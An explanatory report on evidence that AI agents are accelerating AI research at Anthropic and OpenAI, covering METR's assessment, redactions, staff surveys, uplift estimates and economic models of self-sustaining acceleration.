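Claude has become much better at handling vague requests. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days. On the most open-ended tasks, the share of sessions that succeeded without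 correction rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. However, Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, and it might have missed the same mistakes it made while working.

Engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer, also based on Claude, read every proposed change first. The company ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai.

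### Two tests with a fixed goal

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

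The comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52, which depends on how slow the starting code was. For example, AlphaEvolve improved a Gemini kernel by only 23% because Google's experts had already worked hard on it. Anthropic does not say how far a person would get in several days. The test is still good evidence that a general model can now do very well at a job that specialised systems were designed for, since a narrow search needs only an automatic timer and a correctness check.

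A second test left the agents more to decide. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. The score was

$$\frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}},$$

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%.

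The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. If the two people each worked a 40-hour week, the agents worked ten times as many hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring method, so the agents could score each idea, as a hybrid system does. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Many earlier automated searches had the same weakness. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, which TPE could not have done.

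### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude Code to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher went in an unproductive direction. It then showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

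Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. The comparisons covered 129 moments, so the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The researcher had gone astray in all of them, which made the human choice easy to beat. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and the models won only about 20% of those.

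The two results can be combined to estimate how the models would do in ordinary research. If researchers go astray at a fraction $f$ of moments and choose well at the rest, Mythos Preview would win about

$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f)$$

of the comparisons. This is more than half only if $f$ is above 0.68, which would mean that researchers were wrong about two thirds of the time. Real decisions include many that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so this is a rough guide. It suggests that in early 2026 Claude was useful as a second opinion but would have been worse than the researchers if it had made every decision.

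The model also has an advantage because the judge knew the outcome. The judge could see that the researcher's idea had wasted time, but nobody had tried the model's idea, which could seem sensible and still fail when tested.

### How much research AI leads

A company can have AI write nearly all its code while people still lead all its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, addresses this. The first of its three measures is how much AI R&D is done by AI, which Anthropic defines as the extent to which AI, rather than people, is building the next version of itself. The other two measures cover how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its compute.

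Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. This implies that people still led most of that research in autumn 2026. Extending the trend assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the work Claude has already taken on. People probably delegated the easiest parts first, so the trend could slow even if the models keep improving.

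### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it announced that it had met the goal, based on its own measurements. OpenAI defines such an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the questions. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that system could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

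By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so someone who runs four agents for six hours uses three. Until June, total agent time was below total human time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An hour of agent time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time. Usage is very uneven. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

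OpenAI also classified what the agents were doing, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, most of the text that agents produced was code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were producing more text in every category, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share. Counting text understates planning, because a decision that directs a month of work may take one paragraph. But OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

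Agents often needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier determined which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Some of the agents' most useful work may be troubleshooting. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help. No specialised algorithm-improving tool does this job, since each problem is different and there is no score to optimise.

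In August, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so AI agents may explain only part of the increase. More experiments also do not necessarily mean faster progress, because researchers who can test ideas easily may test worse ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

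Usage figures can't show whether better models are arriving sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated that question. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

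Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that also underlies many school and university tests. In the usual form of the theory, a model with capability $C$ is expected to score

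$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D$, where $a$ measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The method estimates all these numbers together from the results of many models on many benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and uses mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's own, as an online profile of the group, *Epoch AI*, explains.

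METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The formula helps to explain this wide range. The expected score depends only on the difference between $C$ and $D$, so the data can't show how far apart two levels of capability are without an assumption about difficulty. The harder the hardest benchmarks are compared with the rest, the bigger the advance made by a model that does well on them. METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and most fitted the data about equally well.

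The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible explanation METR offered is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. The second is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could make comparisons with them misleading.

The unreleased models help to distinguish a lasting change in the rate of progress from a single jump. According to Mowshowitz, the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which made it harder to argue that Claude Mythos had been one large step and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same. The public models alone were consistent with that explanation. METR dated each unreleased model from when most employees could first use it, which is also when it could start helping with research.

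A doubling in pace does not by itself show that AI did the research. The best score on Epoch AI's public index also began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI links that acceleration to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, and to more use of reinforcement learning. METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, so the more recent acceleration is in addition to almost all of the earlier one.

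### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but not what had been removed. It added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the removed evidence should shift their estimates from the wide range that the benchmark analysis supports.

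Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the company's research, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

Anthropic's own estimate was also less definite in its private risk report than in the public version. In the public report, from August 2026, the company stated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup factor just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

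Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for AI-driven progress at a doubling, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

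### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace.

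The 80% is a subjective estimate that METR described as very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more.

Karthik Tadepalli challenged the 80% because testing all those extra ideas takes more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, distinguishes the compute for training a new model from the compute for the many experiments beforehand. METR ruled out the first as an explanation, but that doesn't rule out the second. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress in software is proportional to

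$$L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, from people or AI, and $C$ is the compute available for research.

Suppose AI multiplies effective labour by $K$. Each researcher can then set up $K$ times as many experiments, so Anthropic has a strong reason to supply $K$ times as much compute. The pace is multiplied by $K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this increase and compute 45%. If both effects lie within the 80% that METR attributed to AI, then AI's labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

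If the pace were 1.9 times its earlier level, for example, AI's labour would contribute a factor of about 1.33, the additional compute 1.26, and everything else 1.14. On this view, research compute is a large cause of the acceleration, but a smaller one than AI's labour.

The argument depends on Anthropic having increased research compute by roughly the amount the formula recommends. Tadepalli considers several reasons why it might not have, which Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, sets out:

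- **Compute may become more expensive as a company uses more of it.** Anthropic would then add less, and AI's labour would deserve more of the credit. But the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling before AI's share reached 80%.
- **Anthropic may have been slow to move compute into research.** For AI's share to be 80%, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that thinks constantly about how to divide its chips.
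- **Labour may matter more than the formula assumes.** A 90–10 split in favour of labour would restore most of METR's figure. Tadepalli replies that AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff, which is odd if compute contributes so little.

OpenAI's experience supports the second of these replies. In August 2026, new security rules restricted where its Astra model could run. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. OpenAI could evidently reassign compute quickly, and its researchers had other uses ready for it.

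METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions, in which case METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right. One question is what would have happened without AI assistance. Anthropic supplied extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, and would have had less reason to do so without AI, so that compute belongs in AI's share. The other question is how much faster research would have gone with AI but no additional compute, and Tadepalli's division is more useful for answering it.

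They would still disagree about compute that Anthropic would have bought anyway. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) reports that revenue, which helps pay for that compute, has grown about tenfold a year. Compute that Anthropic bought to meet customer demand is not a result of faster research, although some of it may speed up research.

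The same spending figures also show a weakness in the formula. If research compute had grown fourfold in a year, the formula would predict a pace almost 1.9 times as fast ($4^{0.45}$), even with no change in labour. But spending had been growing quickly for years before October 2025, and the pace did not nearly double every year. Something must have offset the extra compute, most likely the increasing difficulty of finding new improvements. Research compute therefore helps explain the recent change only if it began to grow faster after October 2025. Total spending figures don't show whether this happened, because they also include training and serving customers.

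METR foresaw no significant shortage of compute for experiments in the coming year. This could mean that compute isn't limiting research, but it could equally mean, as Tadepalli argues, that Anthropic can add more. Monthly figures for the compute Anthropic used on experiments would do more to settle the dispute than another formula. Until someone publishes them, estimates of AI's share of the contribution from somewhat under half to about 80% seem reasonable.

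### General agents and the work that people still do

Even at the lower end of that range, general agents have contributed far more at Anthropic than anyone has publicly shown a specialised algorithm-improving tool to contribute at a frontier company, mainly because the agents cover more of the research process. They write ordinary code, find out why jobs crash, watch training runs and set up experiments that people would once have skipped.

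The company figures do not show that general agents are better than narrow tools at the jobs those tools were built for. If an agent writes a script that calls TPE and TPE finds a better learning rate, Anthropic would count the script as Claude's code and OpenAI would count the agent's running time. Neither company's figures would include the optimiser. Neither company has compared teams that have both agents and optimisers with teams that have only one of them. METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings are little evidence about Google, where AlphaEvolve is in regular use.

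Much of the benefit depends on people and agents working together. An Anthropic employee said that people usually have the ideas, and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. Improvements made this way need both the person's idea and the agent's labour, so it makes little sense to attribute them to one or the other. Anthropic's staff now generate many more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing which to pursue has become a larger part of the job.

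The tasks people still do are similar at both companies. People choose the problems, decide which results to trust, recognise when an approach is a dead end, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also review code and step in when long tasks go wrong, although agents are taking over more of both.

Anthropic argues that progress could continue to speed up even if Claude never gets good at choosing problems. It thinks inventions like the Transformer are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The historical evidence supports the claim that large ideas are rare, but Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains they could explain to two of them. If that pattern continues, agents that are excellent at everything except finding such ideas could make the research in between much more productive and still leave the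 largest gains to people. But people who use agents to test ten times as many ideas may find the next large one sooner.

For now, AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by helping people do it, but staff told METR about early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of model training.

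## What researchers report and expect

In a March 2026 poll, 130 employees from across Anthropic's research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model, Anthropic reported in June.

Limiting the question to projects that people would have worked on regardless should exclude work they do only because AI makes it easy, such as the 800 error fixes that Claude made in April. But the question is still hard to answer, because respondents have to imagine their recent work without tools they use all day.

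Anthropic expected the true figure for March to be somewhat lower. It thought many respondents might not have considered their biases or the subtleties of the question, and cited METR's evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. The company still found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff made several claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic's system card for the model, published in April, says that each contribution was real, but smaller than staff first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

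Anthropic's staff surveys for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each. In its February 2026 risk report, the company used a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. The March poll had a much larger sample, but a larger sample can't correct an error that most respondents share.

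### Why self-reports mislead

METR found such an error in an early 2025 trial with 16 open-source software developers. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

The trial is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, because its tools were from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, also attributes part of the misjudgment to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff do not share. But the trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them.

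The trial doesn't show how to correct later surveys. Subtracting its gap of 40 percentage points from Anthropic's fourfold estimate gives 3.6 times, while assuming that people always overestimate by the same ratio gives about 2.7 times. One trial can't show which adjustment is better, or whether either is right for people who use much stronger agents.

METR ran a second trial in late 2025, but such experiments have become difficult to run. According to Kwa, another trial was not possible because AI now helps developers so much that they prefer to work with it. Their reluctance to work without AI suggests that it has become more useful, but this is weaker evidence than a measurement, because developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them.

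An easier method is to study records of people's work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that estimate with the time the person had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures cover only tasks that people gave to Claude Code, and some of those tasks may not have been worth doing without AI.

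### More output and faster people

Suppose a researcher's core work takes four days with AI instead of five. The researcher spends the fifth day having an agent build a data dashboard that would have taken 15 days by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 20 days, so the researcher can truthfully report a fourfold speedup. But if the dashboard is worth almost nothing, the week was hardly more productive than one without AI.

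Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter measure called serial labour acceleration. It is how much faster all of Anthropic's employees would have to work at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, for the company to consider the speed-up a fair exchange for giving up AI. Hiring four times as many people with the same skills would be worth much less than making everyone four times as fast.

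Redwood's rough guess for Mythos Preview was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It calculated what a true fourfold acceleration would mean, using the formula that Tadepalli later applied to Anthropic. With the same amount of compute for experiments, research would go $4^{0.55} \approx 2.15$ times as fast. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would speed up by a factor of

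$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.77.$$

On these assumptions, accelerating research by a factor of about 5.3 would double the pace of progress. Anthropic instead estimated in its April system card that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or a factor of about 40. Progress would then rise with only about the 0.19th power of researchers' output, since $40^{0.19} \approx 2$. By August, Anthropic's private estimate of the speedup from AI was already just below 2. Uplift is unlikely to have grown tenfold in four months, so either the April calculation was wrong or the poll measured something other than the quantity the calculation required.

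METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April to test how much the wording matters. It asked one question about speed, and the median answer was 3 times. It also asked three questions about the value of people's work, such as how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answers to these ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people estimated at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was also far from random.

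### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa avoided self-reports by starting from Anthropic's figure that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day. Let $q_c$ be the amount of code a researcher produces and $q_o$ the amount of everything else, such as planning and writing. A standard formula from economics gives the value of the research as

$$q_c^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta},$$

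where $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If half their time went on code and AI helped with nothing else, the uplift would be $8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$.

Extra code may be useless if researchers lack the time to think about what to do with it, so Kwa tried a more general formula that includes the elasticity of substitution. This measures how easily one kind of work can replace another.

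| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup implied by the eightfold rise | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same output.

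The result depends much more on $\beta$, which Kwa kept at 0.5. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if 30% of time is spent coding and 4.3 if 70% is. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the middle of the answers colleagues and others considered reasonable.

The quality of the code matters too. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who had some tasks with AI allowed and some without wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is inflated to the same degree, real output rose 4.4-fold instead of eightfold. An estimate that also allows for AI being less helpful with important code would put the uplift at about 1.8 to 2.1. On the other hand, Kwa's method ignores any help with tasks other than coding. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

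That estimate uses code from the second quarter of 2026, after the staff poll. In the first quarter, code output was 5.8 times the old level, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.4. Together with Redwood's guess and METR's survey, this makes an uplift of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 more plausible for March than the fourfold median.

### How researchers expect automation to happen

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40–60 minutes each and covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether that would lead to further speed-ups, what milestones to watch for, and what companies and governments should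 do.

Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and eventually runs whole projects. A researcher at a frontier company expected that a model very good at coding would need only a little more work to become good at machine learning research. On this view, progress comes from a general skill that carries over from one part of research to the next.

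One professor instead expected something like "auto ML", in which AI searches through all the choices that affect a model, from its hyperparameters to how it is trained and run. The professor called this "essentially a humongous search" and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student with enough compute. This is close to TPE on a vast scale, although the professor imagined AI directing the search. Earlier automated searches give reason for caution, because they could find only what their designers had made it possible to express.

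Field and colleagues use the professor's answer as an example of the belief that a clear path to automation already exists. But someone who expects a better coding model to lead to automated research could also believe this. The interviewers sometimes asked whether participants expected language models, combinations of systems or a new approach, but Field and colleagues did not publish a count of the answers. The study is therefore better evidence about whether researchers expect automation than about which kind of system they think will achieve it.

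The main division was between researchers at frontier companies, who mostly thought that gradual improvements would be enough, and academics, who more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers had seen their employers' systems improve quickly, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation.

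Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the difficulty lies in checking ideas rather than producing them. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student argued that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. The student also doubted that the language models of 2025 could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. These answers fit Anthropic's finding that its models were poor at improving on researchers' good decisions.

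Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the researchers sought a range of views, so the proportions don't represent the field. One person developed the categories, and Claude sorted the participants' positions on the main disagreements. The reasons participants gave are more informative than the counts.

### Which tools researchers have in mind

Surveys can cover work that benchmarks don't test, such as deciding priorities, explaining results to colleagues or understanding a confusing failure. In its survey, METR asked people how they divided their time and how much they used AI for each activity. Companies can also run surveys about models that outsiders have never used. Surveys could therefore show which parts of research general systems are being used for, even if the estimates of uplift are unreliable.

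They say much less about specialised tools. Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey* asked how Claude affected productivity, with options such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. The March poll compared Mythos Preview with having no AI models. Like the companies' usage figures, the answers will probably attribute to Claude any gain from an optimiser that it ran. Researchers may not think of a program like TPE as AI, in which case they would include it in the month they imagine without AI, and the estimate would leave out its contribution.

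METR asked people how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit, and suggests actually taking away some respondents' access. To compare the two kinds of tool, a company could remove general agents from some research teams and specialised optimisers from others, then have managers judge the results without knowing which tool each team had lost.

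## How the answer changes the takeoff picture

Such an experiment would measure how much of the research process a tool covers and how much it speeds up that part. Many takeoff forecasts depend on these two quantities. Specialised tools can speed up a small share of the work enormously, while general agents speed up most of it by a more modest factor.

### Coverage

Amdahl's law combines the two quantities. If tasks are done one after another and AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, a project that took time $T$ now takes $(1-p)T + pT/s$. The speedup is the old time divided by the new one. A specialised tool that makes 20% of the work 100 times faster gives a speedup of $1/(0.8 + 0.002)$, or about 1.25. An assistant that makes 90% of the work only five times faster gives $1/(0.1 + 0.18)$, or about 3.6. Making the specialised tool even faster would barely help, because the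 other 80% of the work would still take as long as before.

The formula also implies that the biggest gains come last. If AI does its share of the work 100 times faster, automating half of the work doubles the pace of research, automating 90% makes it 9 times faster, and automating 99% makes it 50 times faster. A general system that gradually takes over the research process could therefore have a moderate effect for years, then a much larger one when it reaches the last few tasks.

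Real research departs from the formula in several ways. When tasks run in parallel, speeding one up shortens the project only if it is on the longest chain of dependent steps. People may have to check the AI's work, which adds a new task. The formula also measures only time, not the quality of results, so a search that discovered an advance as important as the Transformer would be worth far more than the hours it saved.

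People also change what they work on when part of their work becomes faster. Kwa considers research that needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took half of researchers' time, even instant coding could at most double code output, because researchers would have only twice as much time for everything else. Code output at Anthropic rose eightfold, or perhaps 4.4-fold after allowing for AI's wordier code. Anthropic's researchers must therefore have changed the mix of their work, unless they wrote a lot of code that didn't help their research.

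### Labour and research compute

Researchers also need compute for experiments. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli and Redwood Research both used, the pace of progress in AI software is proportional to $L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is research compute. The exponents are rough estimates. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling compute as well makes it four times as fast. Doubling the pace without more compute takes about 3.5 times the labour.

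We can combine the two formulas by treating the speedup from Amdahl's law as an increase in labour. The assistant that covers 90% of the work then roughly doubles the pace of software progress, while the specialised tool that covers 20% adds about 13%. This comparison slightly understates the effect of specialised tools, because many of them save compute rather than people's time. A tool that halved the compute needed for every experiment would have the same effect as doubling $C$, speeding up progress by a factor of $2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$.

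Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula sets no upper limit on the speed-up. A thousand times the labour would make progress about 45 times as fast, even with no extra chips. One of the main disagreements about takeoff is whether that is realistic.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

After METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Cotra worked backwards to ask how much AI must be speeding up the company's researchers. The calculation has three steps:

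1. **From overall progress to better methods.** Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, the compute multipliers. On a logarithmic scale, let $a$ be the yearly growth from better methods and $t$ the growth from training compute. To double the total while $t$ stays the same, $a$ must rise to $2a + t$, which is $2 + t/a$ times as much. That is 2.5 times if better methods had supplied two thirds of the growth, and 3 times if they had supplied half. Cotra uses a range of 2–3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.
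2. **From better methods to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so that each has an exponent of 0.5. Labour must then rise by the square of the increase in pace, or 4–9 times.
3. **From starting the acceleration to sustaining it.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring and extra compute used to make up for this at the old pace, but the human workforce can't suddenly grow faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's guess is that the uplift must be about tenfold.

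This is uplift in Redwood Research's stricter sense, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed outside.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a twelvefold uplift. Those reports are weak support, since staff estimates in March were probably well above the true figure. The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. If Anthropic increased that compute in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli thinks likely, the pace of progress would rise in the same proportion, and the second step would need only 2–3 times the labour. Doubled progress could therefore reflect anything from a large but familiar productivity gain to Cotra's tenfold uplift.

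Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how fast new improvements become harder to find.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

In a 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" rather than "recursive self-improvement", because people use the latter term in such different ways. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps getting faster even if the number of people and the amount of compute stay fixed.

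With seven other economists, they derived a condition for it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$r \times e_R \times e_C > 1.$$

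Here $e_C$ is how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and $e_R$ is how much research effort rises when capability improves. The return to research, $r$, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort behind it. It is low when ideas quickly become harder to find, because researchers then need much more effort to keep up the same rate of progress. The product plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's $k$.

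The economists then estimated each part. Algorithmic efficiency had roughly tripled each year, and they assumed that research effort had too, which makes $r$ about 1. For capability, which is harder to measure, they used Epoch AI's index, where each tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort without any new staff or chips, or add roughly 15% more research effort per point.

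The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Even if the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported were accurate, it would come to only 9% per point. That uplift is in labour, which is one part of research effort, so applying Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 lowers the 9% to about 5%.

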